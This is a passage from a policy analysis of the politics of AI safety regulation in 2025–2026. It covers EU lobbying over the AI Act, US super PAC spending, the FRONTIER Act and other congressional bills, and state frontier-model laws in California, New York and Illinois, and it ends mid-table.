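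Some of the lobbying seeks public money. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the Financial Times that companies were lobbying for government support as well as against regulation (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). But that support might mean help with data centres or chips rather than funding for safety research.

### Lobbying over the European rules

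The European Union is a useful test because companies have lobbied there over the AI Act, the code of practice that explains how to comply with it, and a later amendment. The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (2026) covers only the large technology companies, which spent €73 million, led by Meta with €10 million.

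Much of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Drawing on internal documents the group had obtained, *Byte by byte* (2023) argued that the biggest companies had largely kept requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, out of the Act. It came out in November 2023, before the negotiations had finished. The final Act did impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, so lobbying didn't prevent a mandate, though it may have weakened it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

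Thirteen experts began drafting the code of practice in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants commented on it. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts weakened the code until human rights protections became optional. Industry groups still mostly found the code too restrictive, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The US government was also pressing the Commission to weaken the code, so it is hard to say how much the companies achieved by themselves.

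In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend both the AI Act and European data protection law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the proposals with what companies and their trade associations had requested. The table shows three of these comparisons.

| Request | Commission's proposal |
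|---|---|
| DigitalEurope, a trade association: delay the duties for high-risk AI until at least 12 months after the relevant standards appear | Delay these duties by almost a year and a half |
| DigitalEurope: abolish the registration of AI systems | End registration for systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk |
| Google: let companies refuse people's requests for their data if answering takes disproportionate effort | Let companies refuse such requests from people who abuse the right |

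The first proposal is close to the request, but the second is narrower and the third gives companies a different reason to refuse. The German government had also asked for the third change. The campaign groups themselves think that lobbying by insurers was decisive in another change, to the rules for automated decisions. A law that matches a company's request is therefore weak evidence of that company's influence, especially when several groups want the same thing.

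The delay is the companies' clearest success, and a version of it became law in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the Commission had a practical reason to agree, because companies would have struggled to comply before the standards existed. The delayed duties also apply to high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than to the training of frontier models.

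### Two networks of super PACs

The fight over AI rules in the United States moved into the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 and took its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. According to HR NEWS (2026), its largest named donors were OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million, and a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. The network's nonprofit arm can run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors.

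Leading the Future wants a national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws, which in practice means federal preemption. But it doesn't necessarily object to every mandate. In May 2026 it supported Representative Jay Obernolte as one of its "proven legislative champions", Fox News reported, and two months later he announced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency requirements for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes preemption of state laws. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and as of April it had disclosed only Anthropic,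 according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

According to HR NEWS, which relays an investigation by The Intercept, Anthropic required that its donation not be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money could cover other costs and free up other donations for elections.

Both networks have money from people with a stake in frontier AI, and they are fighting over who should regulate it and how strictly. Their advertised aims are about rules, and neither seems to have made research budgets a central issue. Both sides have reasons to support public testing, since a16z and Anthropic have each asked for it.

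### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the networks was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win. Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, sought the nomination. Leading the Future chose him as its first target. It spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit republished.

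Other counts differ. AI safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores, according to Fortune (2026). The Intercept's analysis of federal election filings put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, somewhat less than Bloomberg's total.

In June, Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 35 percent to 39.1 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted. Leading the Future could claim to have defeated the author of a safety law, but Lasher had other advantages. The governor, the retiring congressman, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg all endorsed him, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million to help him.

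Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores by letting him campaign as an opponent of the AI industry. Nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed out. He lost by about four points, a small enough margin that $8 million of advertising could explain it, but so could the endorsements or Bloomberg's $10 million.

The result also did little to advance Leading the Future's policy aims. Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, and told the AI groups that he wouldn't take direction from either side. If he keeps the pledge, the money changed who would represent the district but not how that person would vote on AI.

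The race led two donors to the super PAC Leading the Future to pull back, a clearer retreat than any by the legislators it had hoped to frighten. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

### What the November results measure

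By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won in November, and two of the group's races were still too close to call. Public First backed 17 candidates, 10 of whom won.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One light federal framework instead of many state laws | Stricter duties on developers, with state laws left in force |
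| Spending reported by Bloomberg | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Position on Bores | About $8 million against | About $15 million for |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had the higher win rate, 85 percent to 59 percent, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. The difference therefore doesn't show that it had more influence.

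Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. Another backs five candidates with a 95 percent chance and 12 with a 50 percent chance. Even if neither group's money has any effect, about 42 of the first group's 48 candidates should win, and about 11 of the second group's 17. These hypothetical results are close to those of the real groups.

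The November record also misses possible influence on primaries, which can be close even when the seat is safe in the general election. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. If its money decided some nominations for safe seats, it also decided who sits in Congress. However, it often backed front-runners, including Senate candidates in Louisiana and Oklahoma who had President Trump's support, so a high win rate in primaries would also prove little about its influence.

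Both networks largely stayed out of close races in November. The Intercept found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending on contested general elections. The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. The winning candidates Public First supported included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had led work on AI laws in California and Colorado.

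Published spending totals vary widely. Bloomberg's two figures add up to at least $117 million, while The Intercept's counts add up to about $59 million by 26 October. The Intercept counted direct spending on federal races. Bloomberg's totals may also include spending such as transfers to other committees, advertising that doesn't name a candidate, and the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds' campaign for governor of Florida.

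Even the higher total is small compared with other spending on the election. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Democrats also gained seats across the country while voters were increasingly worried about AI, so the results of a few races can't show what the AI networks achieved.

### Seats, silence or a change of text?

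AI money may have decided a few seats, most plausibly in the Bores primary. But a win helps a donor only if the winner votes the way the donor wants, and several of the winners Leading the Future backed may not. Donalds supported state AI regulation after accepting the group's help. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

The networks' advertisements rarely mentioned AI in the early primaries, according to Political Bytes (2026), and some in Illinois praised Democrats for supporting the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The advertisements weren't designed to win voters over on AI. A campaign like this can help a candidate win, but its message about AI is aimed mostly at other politicians.

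The threat of campaign spending may have affected negotiations before the networks had spent much. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described a proposal that safety advocates accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI. One argument for making the deal quickly was that the new super PACs would soon weaken the advocates' position. Transformer disagreed, partly because it saw little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections. Fairshake's reputation could still influence legislators if they believed it could swing elections.

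It is hard to know how many bills legislators were too frightened to introduce, because nobody keeps a list of them. Public fear of AI also puts pressure on legislators to act. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money.

There is a little more evidence on whether lobbying has changed the text of bills. Bloomberg Government reported that lawmakers dropped provisions from an annual defence bill that would have limited sales of AI chips to China. Nvidia had lobbied on the chip trade, and the removal of these provisions would be worth far more to it than it spent on lobbying. But the Trump administration also approved chip sales to China, so legislators may have been following the president rather than the company.

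AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state AI regulation, according to the Financial Times' reporting in Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Public First hasn't won a federal mandate either. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a group needs only 41 senators to block one. Money is probably more useful for stopping a law than for passing one, and two well-funded networks may mostly block each other's bills. That would leave state mandates and voluntary federal testing in place, although neither network sought this combination.

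### How a study could find an effect

No study yet shows that lobbying or campaign money has made a government choose research funding over a mandate. Birhane and colleagues identified 249 instances of industry tactics in 100 news articles, but they say they didn't try to measure the extent of capture.

A study would have to separate bills that regulate AI safety from bills that fund research on it, and find legislators who faced a greater threat from AI money for reasons unrelated to their views. Senators serve staggered six-year terms, so about a third faced an election in 2026, on dates fixed long before Leading the Future existed. A researcher could compare which bills these senators supported before and after August 2025, and do the same for senators who weren't up for election. The numbers below are invented.

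| | Support for mandate bills, before and after | Support for research bills, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Senators facing election in 2026 | 30%, then 18% | 40%, then 50% |
| Other senators | 30%, then 26% | 40%, then 42% |
| Extra change among those facing election | Down 8 points | Up 8 points |

This pattern would suggest that the threat moved senators from mandates to research funding. If support for mandates fell by 8 points but support for research didn't change, the money would have discouraged senators from backing mandates without moving them to research. The researcher would also need to check earlier election years, because senators might always avoid controversial bills before an election. These senators would also face more pressure from worried voters, which could hide the effect of the money.

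An 8-point change among about 33 senators amounts to fewer than three senators, which could easily be chance. A study of state legislatures would include thousands of legislators and many more AI bills. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was also a warning to state legislators in particular.

Studying lobbying over the wording of laws needs a different method. A researcher could collect every dated request that companies, campaigners and governments made about a bill and compare them with each draft. Unusual wording that first appeared in a company's paper and then in the next draft would be good evidence of influence. The researcher would have to include failed requests to show whether companies succeed more often than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's comparison mostly leaves these out.

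## Why did Congress advance research and testing bills before safety mandates?

In 2026 Congress moved bills on AI research and testing ahead of bills on safety duties. Ordinary legislative procedure can explain much of this, even without lobbying. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, none of which would impose a safety duty on a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, which would impose several, reached the House four weeks later and had not yet had a hearing by mid-September.

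Many of these measures had appeared together in a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both members wanted mandates and public money at the same time, so their preferences don't explain why the research half of the plan moved first. Even so, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the Science Committee's bills had reached the House floor.

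### From one draft to separate bills

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026. It would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also establish CAISI in law, authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and have it license the auditors. For three years, federal law would preempt state laws that specifically target AI development.

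Other parts of the draft covered subjects such as school lessons on AI and penalties for fraud. A few would support safety research, for example with prizes for work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Obernolte and Trahan wrote the draft as a bargain. Obernolte had long wanted preemption, Trahan wanted more oversight of developers, and each accepted the other's demand. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The institute opposed passing it as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

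In the House, a bill goes to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it. Saxena reported that the whole draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, and a delay in any of them could have held up the rest, so the drafters split it. The Science Committee, which oversees NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder of university research, took the bills on research and voluntary standards. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which writes consumer protection law, although LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the Science Committee also received it for the parts within its jurisdiction.

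Splitting the draft into separate bills allowed parts of it to advance, but it also weakened the compromise that tied funding to audits. A legislator who wanted more money for CAISI but disliked audits no longer had to accept both in a single bill and could vote for the money while putting off the audits.

### Ten bills in June

Saxena counted eleven bills that cleared the House Science Committee in July. The committee's record lists ten, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, dates the meeting to 25 June in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026). Saxena may have counted the FRONTIER Act in addition to those ten bills.

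| Bill | Vote | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | 29–0 | Give CAISI a statute and authorize money for it |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | 29–0 | Give researchers shared computing power and data |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | 29–0 | Create a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws |
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) | 29–0 | Write voluntary guidelines on preparing government data for AI |
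| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | 33–0 | Support scholarships and training |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | 35–0 | Write voluntary templates for documenting models |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | 35–0 | Support research on detecting AI-generated content |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | 35–0 | Train people to build and evaluate trustworthy AI |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | 34–1 | Support AI literacy in schools |
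| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) | 34–1 | Improve measurement of data centres' energy and water use |

Only some of this is safety research, and only H.R. 9363 focuses on testing frontier models. At least two of the bills, the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act, date from 2025, so the committee was partly working through older bills.

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a firmer legal footing but no power over developers. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) gives the bill's text before the committee amended it. Under that text, the centre would test models through voluntary agreements and could not make or enforce rules. It could choose whether to publish its assessments. The arrangement would end after five years. The committee's press release, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*,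 presents the ban on regulating as one of the bill's merits.

The committee added some safety work by voice vote. One amendment added interpretability research, and another directed CAISI to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves.

The same bill could make a later mandate harder to enforce. If a developer gave CAISI information for its tests, no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. If CAISI learned from a company's confidential files that a model could help someone build a weapon, an official enforcing the FRONTIER Act might have to obtain the same evidence another way. The restriction is reasonable because companies would probably share less with a tester that passed its findings to a regulator. But a legislature that wants both bills would need to decide how they should work together.

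The committee was also nearly unanimous partly because its members left some proposals out. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted the data centre bill to cover effects on nearby communities. She said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume the committee would consider every amendment.

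### The money that everyone wanted and nobody authorized

CAISI's budget is the best evidence on whether Congress prefers funding to mandates, because several powerful people wanted to increase it.

| Source or proposal | Amount a year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | CAISI received it |
| Loan from a federal technology fund | $5 million for two years | CAISI received it |
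| H.R. 9363, for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | The committee approved it |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | He withdrew it |
| Great American AI Act draft, for 2027 to 2029 | $100 million | The authors split up the draft |

The $20 million would be twice the centre's $10 million appropriation, but only about a third more than its budget this year, which the loan has already raised to about $15 million, according to Transformer. If appropriators gave the centre $10 million again after the loan ran out, its budget would fall by a third, whatever the authorization allowed. CAISI might also need money to repay the loan. Lofgren offered an amendment to authorize repayment, but withdrew it.

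Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for CAISI's responsibilities. Lofgren said she would have supported his figure of $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that CAISI could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Babin also supported an increase, but wanted to authorize CAISI in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill".

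Transformer describes a House rule that keeps new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Its sources said the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but according to the committee's record, Obernolte offered his and then withdrew it. He said publicly that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed. Both explanations could be true, since a sponsor who is unsure of the right amount has little reason to endanger the bill over it.

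Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the 15-person limit on specialists CAISI could hire at higher salaries. Kratsios had said that the centre struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. If it can't pay enough to hire them, extra funding won't let it run many more tests.

The split also dropped the original draft's plan to let CAISI collect fees from auditors and large developers, so H.R. 9363 as introduced relies on appropriations. Comparing $100 million with $20 million is slightly unfair, because the draft would also have required CAISI to license the auditors. Still, Obernolte thought the centre needed about $100 million even without that job.

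### A preference for funding, or for easy bills?

The committee approved cheap, voluntary measures without opposition but put off an expensive one that its chairman, its senior Democrat and the bill's sponsor all favoured in principle. A simple preference for funding doesn't explain this, because it should have made the committee generous with CAISI.

Even some proposals for local grants failed. A Democratic amendment to allow up to eight centres of AI excellence at community and technical colleges was defeated on a recorded vote, although Obernolte and Trahan's draft had included eight such centres in different regions. So was an amendment to put an existing NSF programme for AI research into law. Lowi's theory predicts wide support for such spending. The majority may have objected to the cost, or to accepting the other party's amendments.

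The FRONTIER Act moved more slowly mainly because it would bind companies and override some state laws. Cost doesn't explain the delay, since developers would pay for their own audits. The pattern in 2026 suggests that cheap, voluntary proposals advanced easily, and that either a high cost or a binding requirement was enough to stall one.

This is still weak evidence about what legislators wanted. The FRONTIER Act didn't exist when the Science Committee met in June. The House was also in recess in August and in the weeks before the election, which left little time for hearings. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. A fairer test would be to give the same committee a $100 million research bill and an audit bill without a preemption clause on the same day.

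The audits may be less divisive than the theories predict. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. Republicans did warn that regulation could undermine innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but Democrats mostly criticized preemption.

Proposals can also become stricter over time. A 2024 Senate bill would have let companies choose whether to report AI's environmental effects, while a House bill of June 2026 would make large data centres report every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). This change only loosely fits Doern's idea that governments try gentle measures first, because Congress hadn't passed the voluntary version.

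### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party. The bill has three tiers of duties, and each tier includes the duties of those below it. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
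| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for an annual audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Give a licensed private evaluator continuous access |

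The bill's spending tests, like the one in Anthropic's framework, would cover some well-funded newcomers. Under the June draft, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would have been exempt from the audits.

An auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own plan, while the evaluator would judge whether the plan was good enough. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this arrangement because it keeps technical standards out of the statute, so evaluators can change their methods as the technology changes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators and receive incident reports. The draft gave these duties to CAISI, which would now remain a testing office.

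The bill defines an acceptable level of precaution as one that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this is a weak test. The invented model from earlier had an expected harm of $400 million. If its expected benefits to society were $1 billion, it would pass without the $50 million safeguard, even though the safeguard would bring a net gain of $150 million. A stricter definition would require each further precaution that was worth its cost.

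The penalties are heavier than those in Illinois, at up to $1 million per violation per day. In the same example, the fine had to exceed $80 million to work. A daily fine could pass that level in less than three months if officials imposed the maximum.

### The price of preemption

Congress had already rejected a much broader attempt to displace state laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It failed because hardly any senators were willing to defend it, not because of the filibuster.

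Later proposals offered more federal regulation and asked states to give up less.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | Almost none |
| Draft of June 2026 | Laws that target the development of AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus emergency orders |
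| Trahan's rewrite of November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | More incident reporting, and duties for AI systems that help build new models |

The June draft would have affected laws that had little to do with catastrophe. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would displace a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, Saxena reported. In a letter that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause in court against other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that advocacy groups in Trahan's state asked her to reconsider. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy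 Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

There is a reasonable case for one national rule on catastrophic risk, because the harm would cross state lines and a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the state legislators' letter, agrees that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks, but he wants states to keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud. He objects to a long freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

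Industry groups also make an economic case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of this is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would leave state rules on the use of AI in place and displace only a few duties on the biggest developers.

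Trahan's rewrite, which she outlined on 19 November, would let states set stricter requirements than the federal law, which would become a minimum instead of a maximum. If the federal law required an audit every year and one state required an audit every six months, the state's rule would still apply, whereas under a federal maximum the developer would need only the annual audit. A developer with one safety plan for the whole country would then probably follow the six-month schedule everywhere.

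A floor would satisfy many of the Democrats who disliked the earlier bills, but it would take away most of what Obernolte gained from the bargain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December he hadn't agreed to the changes and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Somebody would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. A state might require more frequent audits but give the auditors less access to the company, and it isn't obvious which rule protects the public better.

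### The votes a mandate would need

A bill that everyone likes can pass quickly, while a disputed one has to survive every stage at which a minority can stop it. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill telling state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it with a filibuster, leaving it with 57 of the 60 votes it needed. The filibuster can stop even a mild bill if it has organised opponents, and mandates have more of them than research and testing bills do.

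The Democrats will have large majorities in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. With 56 senators, the Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass the rewritten FRONTIER Act over a filibuster.

A presidential veto would be much harder to overcome. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump might not veto the bill, particularly if some Republicans supported it. But in February 2026 his administration told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill there, and in March it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A federal law that let stricter state laws survive would be hard to reconcile with those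 positions.

Committee rivalry may also continue. The incoming House Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, which could consider research and mandates together. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel in November to protect their own jurisdictions. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce. As chair, he would have a large say in whether the FRONTIER Act gets a vote.

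Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027 expires, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. That includes the Science Committee's ten bills and the FRONTIER Act. The research bills could therefore lose their lead, although a unanimous vote in one Congress makes it easier to start again in the next.

### What the president did without Congress

While Congress was sorting out its committees, the executive branch used its existing powers to restrict particular models. It put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

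According to Transformer, the decision on Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The government had acted much faster than a legislature could, but a developer in Anthropic's position would have found it hard to know what evidence would change the decision, or whom to persuade.

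The administration kept routine testing voluntary. Just before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the order as a retreat from stricter oversight. In the White House accord of September, companies also promised independent audits, which the FRONTIER Act would require of large developers.

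The president also tried to weaken state AI laws without new legislation. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president can start lawsuits and attach conditions to some grants, but overriding a state law generally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal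 law.

The FRONTIER Act would give the executive branch a clearer but limited power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or release after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

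Under the bill, no federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The administration might still be able to use export controls by citing another reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival, so the bill might not prevent another dispute like the one over Mythos and Fable.

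## Why did American states pass mandates first?

By the time the FRONTIER Act reached the House in July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a safety mandate for frontier developers. None of them seems to have tried its own testing institute or voluntary safety agreement first. If the states are counted separately, they are three pieces of evidence against Doern's claim that governments begin with the gentlest instrument.

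The table compares their laws with SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, and with two 2026 California laws on auditors. The first four bills in the table all use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The other three, which became law, use the $500 million revenue test instead.

| Bill | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
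|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Safety plan before training, a way to shut the model down, yearly audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | A tenth of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat violations | Never |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
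| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Similar to the RAISE Act, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, but 2028 for safety plans and audits |
| SB 813 (California, 2026) | Evaluators who want the state's approval must show expertise and independence | Loss of approval | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 |
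| AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Auditors must register and stay independent of the companies they audit | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the first three enacted laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers release their models in all three states.

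### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's frontier bills. The first, SB 1047, would have gone much further than the second, SB 53. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk and set up a state board to oversee developers. It would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power for training. The developer of a model trained on $1 billion of computing could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a violation that caused harm or an imminent danger. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

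Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but called for rules that were based on evidence and could keep up with the technology. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a system was used in a risky setting.

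Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the question. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would disclose how they assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The report did not endorse any bill.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, before the experts finished. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May. That version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster but did not require safety plans. Wiener added those in July, drawing on the experts' report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. When the bill returned to the Senate in September, senators passed it 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

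These two votes are a useful test of Lowi's theory because the same senators considered the same bill less than four months apart. Eight of them opposed it only after it included a mandate on developers. The comparison is imperfect because protecting whistleblowers is also a duty on companies, but the votes fit the prediction that public investment attracts broader support.

The bill also became milder between July and September.

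| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in mid-2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
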